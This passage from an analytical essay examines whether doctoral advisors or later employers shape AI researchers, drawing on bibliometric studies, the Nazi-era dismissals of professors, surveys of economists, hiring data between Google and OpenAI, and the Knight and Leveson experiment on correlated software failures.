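N is the number of papers someone has published so far, F is the number of fields those papers cover, and β measures how fast F grows with N. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers increased his number of fields by about 65%. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, β is 0.23, and each doubling increased the number of fields by about 17%.

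Among 87,840 scientists with known advisors, students tended to have a β similar to their advisor's. The resemblance was slightly weaker for students who came later in an advisor's career and for those much younger than the advisor. Lin and colleagues suggest that advisors pass on a research style and have less influence as they grow older. This would fit Leike's warning that famous professors have little time for each student.

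Selection could produce the same pattern. A student with wide interests will avoid a professor who has studied one particle for 30 years, and a well-known late-career professor may attract applicants with more varied interests. Disciplines also differ in how much researchers move between topics, and most students stay in their advisor's discipline. Without a measure of the students' breadth before the doctorate, it is unclear how much of the correlation the advisors caused.

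Lin and colleagues also identified the work that each of 2.7 million scientists cited most often, and when in the scientist's career it appeared. Scientists generally stayed attached to work they encountered early in their careers. The quarter whose work ranged most widely were more likely to adopt newer work as their main reference. If this applies to AI, the physicists and neuroscientists who now lead parts of the frontier labs may rely less on what they read as students than their colleagues who never changed field do. However, a favourite early paper indicates when someone trained more than who taught them, since students all over the world read the same papers in the same year.

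### Continuing contact

Former students who still work with their advisors may resemble them for that reason, even if the doctorate left no lasting mark. Such continued collaboration is uncommon among computer scientists. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, studied 3,401 people who had published for at least five years after their doctorates. About 57% stopped writing papers with their advisor almost immediately, 34% tapered off over roughly five years, and 9% continued at a high rate. Among those still publishing ten years after the degree, only 3% had kept up a high rate.

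Students can also stay in touch with an advisor's wider circle. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, examined 250,838 advisor–student pairs at 312 American universities. They checked whether graduates kept working, without the advisor, with people who had co-authored papers with both student and advisor. Most graduates did not do so within five years. In mathematics and computing, the odds of doing so were 24% higher if the advisor was more than 20 years past the doctorate than if the advisor was within ten years of it. Established professors in these fields seem to pass on contacts more readily, although Hong and colleagues found the opposite in medicine.

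Most computer scientists, then, stop working with their advisor soon after the degree. Any resemblance remaining ten years later must come mainly from what the student learned, what the student was like beforehand, or influences the two still share, such as the same literature. Papers do not record conversations or private messages, and both studies miss people who joined a lab and stopped publishing, so old friends at rival labs may be in closer touch than these figures suggest.

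### Success

Far more research exists on whether good advisors produce successful students, partly because citations and prizes are easy to count. *The academic Great Gatsby Curve* (Sun, Caccioli and colleagues, 2023) covers 245,506 pairs of mentors and students in 22 disciplines. It ranks mentors by citations to their work from the five years up to the end of the relationship, and students by citations to their work from the five years starting then. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.36 for graduate students and 0.27 for postdoctoral researchers, and it was 0.32 in computer science. Successful professors tend to have successful students, but there are many exceptions.

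Part of this correlation is an artefact, because the final year of the relationship falls within both periods and a joint paper from that year raises both people's scores. The correlation was also weaker at the most prestigious universities, which supply a large share of the frontier labs' staff. The pairs, like the advisors in Lin and colleagues' study, come from Academic Family Tree, a website that relies on volunteers. The site began with neuroscience, and Ke, Liang and colleagues (2021) caution in *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations* that the researchers on it may not be representative.

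It is also uncertain whether the doctoral advisor is the mentor who matters most. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had done both a doctorate and a postdoc, and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than doctoral advisors did. AI researchers may not spend years in postdoctoral posts, as biomedical scientists often do, but LeCun's year with Hinton in Toronto should perhaps count for more than it does in a family tree based only on doctoral advisors.

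### Students who leave their advisor's topic

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to remove the effect of selection by matching similar mentors. They followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and formed groups of six mentors with nearly identical records on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and the rank of their university. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. Students could not have known in advance who would win, so the six mentors should have attracted equally able students.

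The students looked similar at graduation. Their first jobs were at universities of similar rank, and a sample of them did not differ in IQ. But those who studied under the future prizewinners had about twice the odds of winning a prize, and 1.4 times the odds of election to the US National Academy of Sciences. These estimates adjust for differences in the students' citations and co-authors, among other things.

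This advantage took about ten years to appear. Until then, the students of the other mentors were cited more, averaging 37 citations a year against 28 for the students of future prizewinners. The delay would make sense if the prizewinners' students had learned to pick harder and more original problems. The later success could also reflect the mentors' prizes, since many mentors had probably won by then and a prizewinner's recommendation carries weight. Matching on a published record cannot rule out selection either, because a perceptive student may notice an exciting research programme before it is widely cited.

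Students who worked on different topics from their mentor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor won more prizes. Ma and colleagues suggest that the best mentors teach skills that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem, frame a question or respond to a reviewer, and that students can apply these to any subject, but they did not measure such skills. Causation may also run the other way, because the strongest students are the most able to work independently.

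If Ma and colleagues are right, comparing the topics of academic siblings' papers is a poor test of an advisor's influence. Two siblings could work on different problems and still have the same idea of what makes a problem worth solving. If labs hire the most successful graduates, they may also be hiring the ones who have moved furthest from their advisors' topics.

### When the professors were expelled

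The best evidence that doctoral training has effects of its own comes from Nazi Germany. In 1933 and 1934 the new government dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, most of them because they were Jewish or had a Jewish parent or grandparent. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 and Berlin University five of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors accounted for 47% of the citations to the whole group's recent work. Most soon left the country, and almost none could keep supervising their students.

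In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to measure how much the quality of a department affects its doctoral students. He had records of 690 people who took mathematics doctorates at German universities between 1923 and 1938, including their later careers. He compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that did not. Because this method compares each department with its own past, the result is not biased by lasting differences between departments, such as Göttingen attracting better students than Rostock. The method assumes that, without the dismissals, results in both groups of departments would have followed the same trend.

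Waldinger measured quality by how often other mathematicians cited a department's professors. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, raised a student's chance of publishing the thesis in a leading journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. The same increase raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%, and added 6.3 lifetime citations to an average of 11. Times Higher Education reported that the students of highly cited professors suffered most from the dismissals.

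The students did not choose the dismissals, so selection is a much less plausible explanation here than in the studies that compare advisors with their students. The doctoral years also seem particularly sensitive, since *Peer Effects in Science*, which uses the same dismissals, found that the quality of local colleagues did not affect established professors' productivity.

The effects on careers lasted for decades, but this does not show that the training permanently changed how the students thought. Publishing a thesis in a leading journal helps a student get a first academic job, which gives them time to research and write more papers. A modest advantage at 27 could therefore keep growing long after everything the professor taught had gone out of date. Waldinger also measured the quality of whole departments, not the influence of individual advisors, and had no information on what the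 students believed.

An analyst could do a similar study of the professors who left for AI companies in 2026, comparing students who lost their advisor halfway through their doctorate with students of the same advisor who had just graduated. It would be a weaker test than Waldinger's, because these professors chose to leave and some will take their best students along, as Hinton did.

### Economists' opinions

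Economics is a good field for testing whether doctoral training shapes opinions, because economists have long associated Chicago with distrust of government intervention and MIT, Harvard and Berkeley with more willingness to use it. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, tested this reputation with a panel that the University of Chicago's business school had set up. The panel drew equally on the top seven American departments and covered a range of ages and political views. Members said whether they agreed with, disagreed with or were uncertain about each of 80 policy statements, and rated their confidence from one to ten.

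Gordon and Dahl calculated how closely each of the 820 pairs of panel members agreed, after allowing for how the whole panel had answered each question. The average correlation was 0.083. It was 0.008 higher for pairs with doctorates from the same school, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and currently teaching in the same department made no more difference. The correlation was noticeably higher, by 0.038, for pairs with the same area of expertise.

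The panel could have missed a modest effect of doctoral school. Its 820 pairs come from only 41 people, and the margin of error includes a true effect of nearly 0.04, about as large as the effect of shared expertise. But the result counts against the idea of rival camps. When Gordon and Dahl looked only at statements that should divide supporters of free markets from critics of them, they again found no sign that members fell into two groups.

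Doctoral school did predict how confident the members were. Those with Chicago doctorates rated their confidence 1.5 points higher than those with Berkeley doctorates, and those with MIT doctorates rated theirs 1.3 points higher, after Gordon and Dahl allowed for current employer, age group and expertise. The average rating was 6.1. With 41 people spread over several doctoral schools, a few unusually confident members could account for much of this, and confident students may prefer Chicago. It would still be worth checking for the same pattern among AI researchers, because two heads of safety could agree that a model is probably harmless while only one is sure enough to release it.

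Members agreed most on questions with a large body of research. On these questions, the share who answered "uncertain" was about 25 percentage points lower than on questions with no research, and the share who rejected the majority view was eight points lower. Training may therefore have more influence on opinions about AI safety, where many important questions have little evidence behind them. However, Gordon and Dahl's results do not show that training has more influence where evidence is scarce.

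### Central bankers' leanings

*Perceived FOMC* (Bordo and Istrefi, 2023), a study of American central bankers, points the other way. The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its members are often described as hawks, who worry most about inflation, or doves, who worry most about unemployment. The study found that members who had graduated from a university linked to the Chicago school of economics were more likely to be hawks. Doves were more likely to have been born when unemployment was high and to have graduated from universities with strong Keynesian beliefs, which favour government action against unemployment.

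According to AIER, an American economic research institute, the study covers the 130 people who served on the committee between 1963 and 2015. An earlier version from 2018 reported that the press saw about 70% of members as keeping the same leaning throughout. The rest changed sides or never acquired a clear label. A leaning could last whether it came from a professor, childhood or temperament.

Bordo and Istrefi took the labels from newspaper coverage. A journalist who knows that a new member studied at Chicago may be quicker to call that person a hawk, which would make education and leaning appear linked even if they were not. Selection may also contribute to the link, since students who distrust government may choose Chicago, and a president who wants a hawk may look for one among Chicago graduates.

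The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Gordon and Dahl's statements were mostly about what a policy would do, a question that evidence can help settle. Hawks and doves may agree about the likely effects of an interest rate rise and still differ over whether inflation or unemployment is worse. Training, or the selection that goes with it, could affect such priorities more than factual judgements. Deciding whether to release an AI model is like the committee's work in some ways, since a few people must weigh one harm against another without all the evidence. The central bankers are therefore the more relevant comparison, although they provide weaker evidence of a training effect.

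### AI researchers' opinions

One survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), compared AI researchers' views by where they had studied, though only by continent. It asked people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of this within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

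The gap is large, but it cannot be attributed to doctoral training. The survey grouped researchers by the continent where they earned their bachelor's degree, and continents differ in upbringing, language and local press as well as in universities. The answers also date from 2016, and AI has since advanced enough to change many people's forecasts. The survey does show that researchers who publish at the same conferences can have very different expectations depending on where they studied as undergraduates.

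A better survey would record each person's doctoral advisor and ask about matters that played no part in choosing that advisor. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) explain in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* that people choose each other for a few traits that matter to the relationship, and are then also exposed to interests and attitudes they did not choose. Two students may pick the same professor because they want to work on reinforcement learning. If they later agree that it is important, selection is the obvious explanation. If they also agree on whether companies should publish their models, and the professor has strong views about this, the professor's influence becomes a more likely explanation.

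Such a survey would have to reach several hundred researchers, because the labs' leaders include only two pairs who shared an advisor, and those pairs could agree or disagree by chance. It would also have to include researchers who shared an advisor but never an employer, and ask everyone what they thought before starting the doctorate. People remember their earlier opinions badly, so it would be better to survey new doctoral students now and again in ten years.

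## Comparing doctoral training with later employers

Even if a doctorate has a lasting influence on a researcher, a later employer could have a greater one. Leike, for example, took up experiments around the time he joined DeepMind, after years of theoretical work under Hutter. People who change jobs are the most useful to study, because their employer changes while their doctorate stays the same. If a researcher's habits change soon after a move, the new lab is the most likely cause. Habits that persist through several moves probably formed before the first job.

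### The person-and-employer equation

Labour economists have a similar problem when they ask whether well-paid workers are unusually skilled or simply work for generous companies. Their standard equation splits an outcome into three parts:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the outcome for person i in year t, such as a wage, a number of papers or an answer to a survey. The person effect, αᵢ, stays with person i from job to job. The employer effect, ψⱼ, is the same for everyone at employer j, where person i works that year. The error, εᵢₜ, covers everything else, such as a lucky year. Analysts usually add terms for age and calendar year so that they don't mistake a change in the whole field for the effect of one employer.

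The person effect includes doctoral training, talent, temperament, upbringing and everything else that was in place before the first job. The equation cannot separate these, because none of them changes when the person changes employers. An analyst can compare the average person effects of two professors' former students, but the difference will combine the training effect with the selection effect.

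### An invented example with two advisors and two labs

In this invented example, Ana and Ben took their doctorates under Professor Reed, and Chloe and Dev took theirs under Professor Stone. Each of the four works at one of two labs, Alder or Birch. Every year, they say in a survey how many of ten listed safety tests they think a model should have to pass before release.

| Researcher | Advisor | First year | Second year |
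|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Reed | 8, at Alder | 6, at Birch |
| Ben | Reed | 9, at Alder | 9, at Alder |
| Chloe | Stone | 3, at Birch | 5, at Alder |
| Dev | Stone | 4, at Birch | 4, at Birch |

In the first year, the average is 8.5 at Alder and 3.5 at Birch. Reed's students all work at Alder and Stone's all work at Birch, so the five-point gap could come from the labs, the advisors or both. Ana's answer later falls by two when she leaves Alder, and Chloe's rises by two when she joins it, so Alder's effect is two points higher than Birch's. If Birch's effect is set at zero, the person effects are 6 for Ana, 7 for Ben, 3 for Chloe and 4 for Dev, so Reed's students average 6.5 and Stone's 3.5. Two points of the original gap therefore come from the labs and three from the people.

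Doctoral training does not account for all of those three points. If Reed's future students had already averaged two points more than Stone's before starting their doctorates, training could explain only the remaining point.

The equation also assumes that an employer's influence ends on the day someone leaves, which is doubtful if researchers carry habits from lab to lab. Suppose the true gap between the labs is four points, and people keep half of the old lab's influence during their first year at the new one. Ana's and Chloe's answers would still each change by two points, and the analyst would still attribute two points to the labs and three to the people, when the correct split is four and one. The analyst would be mistaking a former employer's influence for something the researchers brought from university. Following Ana and Chloe for longer would reveal the error, because Ana's answer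 would keep falling towards 4 and Chloe's would keep rising towards 7.

Another problem is that people may move because they have already changed their minds. If Ana left Alder because she had come to think its testing excessive, her change of view would look like an effect of Birch even though it came before the move. Several years of answers from before each move would help detect this.

Two movers are enough here only because the invented numbers contain no error. A real study would need many movers, and it could compare two labs only if a chain of movers connected them. Studies of actual researchers have mostly used outcomes that are easier to count than judgement, such as papers and citations.

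### Papers follow the workplace, citations follow both

The closest test in computer science is *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019). They studied 2,453 professors at all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada, and compared their output in the five years before and after their first faculty job. They matched pairs of people by age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral experience instead of estimating the equation.

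Some pairs worked at similarly prestigious departments but had doctorates of different prestige. The person with the more prestigious doctorate published more in 52% of 359 pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. However, in a smaller set of 129 pairs, the person from the more prestigious university received an average of 301 more citations.

In 194 other pairs, the two people had similar doctorates and similar records before they were hired, but took jobs at different levels of prestige. The person at the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers over the five years and received an average of 344 more citations. The median difference in citations was only 112, so a few very successful people account for much of the average.

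The number of papers therefore seems to depend on where people work, and the number of citations on both where they work and where they trained. But comparing people in similar jobs may hide some of the effect of training. A department that hires one person from a famous university and another from an obscure one may have required stronger evidence of ability from the second. If so, the second person's greater ability could offset the benefit of the first person's training. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, made a simpler comparison and did find that graduates of elite departments published more at the start of their careers.

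Way and colleagues also examined why prestigious departments have more productive professors. Hiring explained little, since people who took jobs ten ranks higher had published only 0.28 more papers in the previous five years. Newcomers generally did not adapt to local norms, as only 39% had a publication rate after the move that was closer to their new department's median than to their own earlier rate. Prestigious departments were also no more likely to lose people. Way and colleagues conclude that the departments' resources explain the difference, and output was higher in departments with more doctoral students per professor.

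The 39% figure may be the most informative of these results on whether working habits last. Most people's output stayed closer to their own past level than to their colleagues', as one would expect if they brought their habits with them. The study measured the prestige of whole departments, so this result cannot show whether those habits came from an advisor.

### Losing good colleagues

*Peer Effects in Science* reports that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts during the Nazi dismissals were no less productive afterwards, even if they had lost very eminent colleagues. If a workplace influences people through their colleagues, such losses should have made them less productive.

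Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, estimated that losing a tenth of its scientific talent lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, while losing a tenth of its buildings and equipment to wartime bombing lowered output by about 0.05. A department's output can fall even if the scientists who stay work as well as before, because it loses the work of those who leave.

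German professors of the 1930s are a poor model for a frontier lab, so evidence about them doesn't show that the lab's staff learn little from the people around them. The professors could work for years without depending on nearby colleagues, whereas hundreds of people may contribute to one AI model. Co-authors are a closer comparison, and another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of a professor's co-authors strongly affected the professor's productivity.

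### What changes when AI researchers join a company

Akcigit and colleagues' *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a study of 42,000 AI researchers, covers a setting closer to the labs. It compares academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Comparing only people who moved is sensible, because those who never move may differ in ambition or family circumstances. The study also compares each researcher with their own earlier record, which removes the person effect, including whatever the doctorate contributed.

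The two groups followed similar trends before the move. Three years after it, those in industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year, a fall of about a third relative to the other group. They wrote 65% fewer papers, obtained about six times as many patents and earned 63% more.

An employer can thus transform a researcher's visible output within three years. But companies decide what their staff may publish and which inventions to patent, so output could change this much even if the researcher's thinking doesn't. Someone who joins a secretive lab may apply the same standard of evidence as before, in documents that outsiders never see. The study also defines "industry" as every employer outside higher education, and its records end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

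### Ideas that arrive with a new recruit

Employers influence the people they hire, but recruits also bring ideas with them, which is how ideas from doctoral training could reach a lab. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, measured how often this happens in university computer science. They searched the titles of 200,476 papers for five research topics and noted when each department first took one up.

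A topic counted as arriving through hiring if the first person to work on it was a new professor who had published on it before starting the job or within two years of starting. Of 241 cases, 88 (37%) met this definition. Some would meet it by chance, because departments are always hiring. Morgan and colleagues estimated how many by shuffling the titles at random among the papers and counting again.

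| Topic | Arrived through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

For four topics, hiring accounts for 10 to 27 percentage points more of the spread than chance would. For deep learning, the method behind every frontier model, the difference is negligible. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the topic was so popular that many established professors took it up on their own, or that gaps in the data hid some cases of spread through hiring. A popular method can spread through papers and talks without anyone changing jobs, as the attention mechanism did.

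When hiring brought a topic to a new department, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one 81% of the time. Only 18 of the 205 departments had trained half of all the professors, so those few had far more opportunities than the rest to spread their ideas through hiring. But professors who work on the same topic can hold different views of it. For example, two new professors could both bring deep learning to their departments and disagree about whether its results are reliable.

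### What each channel can carry

Undark's report on the 2019 study, *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?*, quotes a remark that the training environment "teaches you how to do research". Such lessons are general enough to still apply when a researcher changes subject, but they are often old. Leike finished his thesis in 2016, two years before OpenAI released its first GPT model, so Hutter cannot have taught him about the particular failings of chatbots.

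Someone who moves between labs can bring unpublished knowledge that is only weeks old. According to a single unnamed source quoted by The Information, OpenAI hired at least five Google AI employees in the months before ChatGPT's release, and they were instrumental in getting the chatbot ready. A doctoral programme could not have taught them what they knew about Google's unreleased systems.

Noam Shazeer's career shows how often one person can make such a transfer. He left Google in 2021 to lead the chatbot company Character.AI. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back with key colleagues and the company's technology, according to Haranas (2026) in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*. He moved to OpenAI in June 2026, the same week Jumper moved to Anthropic, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Two of Google's competitors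 each gained a senior researcher with up-to-date knowledge of its work. Confidentiality agreements can forbid recruits to take documents or describe secret methods, but it's hard to stop them from avoiding an experiment they know has failed.

A flaw that a researcher brings from a previous employer is likely to be specific, such as a faulty way of filtering data, and a lab can find and replace it. A flaw from doctoral training is more likely to be a general assumption, such as that good average performance is enough. That would be harder to notice, particularly if everyone who reviews the work shares it.

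### Google as a shared source for OpenAI

In 2026 Business Insider analysed where OpenAI's staff had worked before. Google supplied roughly a quarter of hires, and Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together supplied nearly half over three years, as quoted in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. Yu's *Career opportunities at OpenAI* reports that the figures came from the data company Live Data Technologies and cover 1,300 LinkedIn profiles from January 2023 to March 2026. Yu attributes nearly half of the hires to Meta, Apple and Microsoft alone, which looks like a misreading of Business Insider's analysis.

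No university accounts for close to a quarter of OpenAI's employees; Stanford, the largest source, accounts for 13% on the higher of two estimates. The difference between Google and the universities is larger when counted in pairs. If a quarter of hires came from Google, the chance that two random hires both did is about 6%. The chance that two random employees have any university in common is about 5%. Google alone therefore connects at least as many pairs as all the universities combined, though the comparison is rough because the Google and university figures cover different groups of staff.

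The link to Google itself is even stronger. Because everyone at Google DeepMind works for Google, a random OpenAI hire has about a one in four chance of having worked for the same employer as a random DeepMind researcher.

"Google" may be as loose a category as "Berkeley", however. An engineer from its advertising business and a researcher from DeepMind may share only an employer. It would be fairer to compare doctoral groups with research teams, but the hiring figures don't identify teams. Two organisation charts suggest that many of the moves do involve AI research. Palazzolo and Muppidi note that many of OpenAI's technical staff came from companies with large machine-learning research units. The Information found that Google's Brain and DeepMind teams appeared repeatedly in the work histories of leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The same few teams at Google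 may therefore have shaped people at several of its rivals.

In the same data, OpenAI's American employees have an average tenure of about 16 months (Yu and TalentProfile, *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026*, 2026). That doesn't necessarily mean people leave quickly, because a company that grows from about 1,000 people to more than 4,000 will have a short average tenure even if everyone stays. With steady growth over those 39 months and no departures, the newcomers would average less than 20 months. An earlier analysis points to low turnover. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter supporting its chief executive, Sam Altman, when the board briefly removed him. When Live Data Technologies later traced the 702 signatories, the vast majority were still at the company, as reported in Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval but overall turnover is shockingly low*.

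Short tenure still affects what people know. The average American employee at OpenAI has been there for 16 months, so anything learned in a previous job at Google is recent, while a doctorate may be ten years old. But a doctorate takes four to six years, roughly three to four and a half times as long as the average employee has spent at OpenAI. If habits of judgement take years to form, most of the staff have not been there long enough to acquire new ones.

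### Doctoral ties partly determine who moves where

The comparison treats education and employment as separate, but one leads to the other. Hinton, Sutskever and Krizhevsky, who joined Google together, were already connected through doctoral training. Way and colleagues note that among computer science professors, the prestige of the doctorate strongly influences the prestige of the first job, and that job then affects output. Training could therefore greatly affect a career even if it had no direct effect on anyone's work.

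Something similar probably happens in industry. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer science researchers and found that papers at AI conferences predict a move to a top technology company more strongly than a move to a university post. A professor who is good at getting students' papers into those conferences therefore also helps the students get jobs at those companies.

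In the invented example, suppose Reed recommended Ana and Ben to Alder, and they would otherwise have gone to Birch. The two points that came from working at Alder would then be an indirect result of studying under Reed. Removing the employer effect leaves a gap of three points, which omits this indirect influence. The full gap of five points includes it, but overstates Reed's influence if Ana and Ben would have joined Alder anyway. It is therefore sensible to report both figures.

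An analyst could measure how much doctoral ties influence where people work by checking whether each new recruit already had an academic sibling at the lab, and whether they had one at labs of similar size that were hiring in the same field. If siblings are far more common at the labs recruits joined than at the others, the tie probably affected the recruits' choice or the lab's. Events that move whole teams would also help. For example, the colleagues who went to Google with Shazeer in 2024 changed employer because of a deal between two companies, so their individual opinions are less likely to explain the move.

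The objection is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem that doctoral training shapes researchers more deeply than later employers do. A professor could strongly influence where students work without much affecting how they think. Two labs that hire through the same professor would then have similar staff, and perhaps similar gaps in expertise, even though the staff had not learned the same judgement from that professor.

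### Is shared training deeper than job moves?

Shared doctoral training almost by definition meets the first criterion for a "deeper" influence, which is that it comes before any job at a lab. But it cannot have influenced people without a doctorate, who were the majority of the original ChatGPT team. Academic and company influence can also overlap when professors work for companies. LeCun became the first director of Meta's AI research while keeping his post at New York University, so some of his students may have absorbed the company's priorities from him.

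Shared training does worse on the second criterion, connecting labs that job moves do not. According to Yu, people who left OpenAI have gone to more than 150 organisations, and Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines have each hired more than 15 of them. Doctoral ties among those labs add few new connections. They could add more between American and Chinese labs, where direct moves seem less common, as with the link between Safe Superintelligence and Moonshot. But only about one in 190 pairings of a ChatGPT contributor with a DeepSeek author shared a university, so even there the ties are probably sparse.

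The third criterion is that the influence must be harder to undo than a habit picked up at work. Some evidence supports this. Manzo found that students kept nearly nine-tenths of their resemblance to their advisor's writing in later papers, and most of the professors Way and colleagues studied stayed closer to their old publication rate than to their new department's. But within three years of moving to industry, AI researchers had changed how much they published. These studies measure style and output, and none shows whether a researcher's judgement of risk survives a change of employer.

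What people bring from a previous lab seems much less durable than their doctoral training, since knowledge of how to train last year's model soon loses its value. But two labs can continue to share an influence even if no individual retains it for long. As long as OpenAI takes a quarter of its recruits from Google, newcomers will keep bringing in what earlier recruits have forgotten.

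## Testing whether shared training leads to shared mistakes

Two labs could share a professor's habits without harm, as long as those habits don't make both labs miss the same fault. Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. To guard against programming errors in aircraft and railway signals, some companies had separate teams write the same program, then compared the outputs of the versions as they ran. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. Engineers worked out why versions usually don't fail independently, and one experiment tested whether programmers at different universities make different mistakes.

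### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a model on the idea that programmers tend to go wrong in the same places. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain it with a difficulty function, θ(x), which is the probability that a team of a given kind fails on problem x. Two such teams, working separately, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all problems gives:

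P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what the answer would be under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every problem is equally hard.

Suppose teams with the same training fail 82% of the time on the hardest tenth of problems and 2% of the time on the rest. Their mean failure rate is 10% (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02). If their failures were independent, two teams would both fail on 1% of problems. Instead, even if they have never spoken, both fail on 6.8% (0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02²), so when one team fails on a problem, there is a 68% chance that the other does too.

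Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams A and B that use different methods and may therefore find different problems hard. The variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

If team B also fails on 10% of problems overall, but a completely different tenth is hard for it, joint failure falls to 0.36%. That is below the 1% expected if failures were independent, because each team is strong where the other is weak. If half of the hard problems are the same for both teams, joint failure is 3.6%. Negative covariance is probably rare in practice. Littlewood and colleagues mention one example, from an experiment with planted errors, and call it contrived.

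For AI, the teams could be the safety staff of two labs and the problems could be possible flaws in a model. Some flaws are hard for anyone to find, so two labs missing the same flaw would not show that their training was to blame. A better test, based on the two formulas, is to compare pairs of teams from the same doctoral group with pairs from different groups. The average joint failure rate within groups, minus the rate across groups, equals half the mean squared difference between the two difficulty functions. This gap in failure rates is zero if the groups find the same problems equally hard, and it is 6.4 percentage points in the example.

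### Twenty-seven programs from two universities

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of whether separate programmers fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random ones.

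Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in a thousand. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the same tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson found that every common fault they had analysed involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart. In their published counts, two programs from the same university failed together on an average of 14.7 tests, and two from different universities on 10.9. Both averages are at least 30 times what would be expected if the programs failed independently. The gap may mean that attending the same university makes shared failures more likely, but it could easily be due to chance because a few programs account for much of the total. One Irvine program's joint failures with two Virginia programs make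 up more than a third of all joint failures across universities.

The experiment provides less information about the students' individual backgrounds. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, 14 were still working on a first degree, and the others had first degrees in subjects including mathematics, biology and astronomy. To protect the students' identities, Knight and Leveson did not link these details to particular programs.

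A common education could still have contributed to the failures. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers, and Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis. If computing courses everywhere neglect the same topic, students at Virginia and Irvine will have the same gap. Testing this would require a third group that had learned to program quite differently. The result is therefore evidence against blind spots specific to each university, but not against ones shared by the whole discipline.

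Despite shared failures, a majority vote among three programs failed on about four tests in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 for a single program. Littlewood and colleagues caution that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They said its student programmers had worked casually, without proper development standards, on a program that was too small and with too little testing. In the critics' own experiment, six teams produced programs with very few identical faults, including only one matching pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

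Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether its programs failed independently. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

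The reply is convincing on independence, but all of these experiments used students, and professionals might behave differently. Knight and Leveson thought that students' errors would, if anything, be more random than professionals'. They also mentioned an Irvine participant with over ten years of professional experience, whose program failed on the same inputs as one written by a Virginia student with none.

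Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce joint failures. The reply also cites a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures, and suggests this is because people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. If that holds for AI, an outside evaluator with the same background as a lab's staff may not catch what the staff missed.

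### Shared errors between AI models

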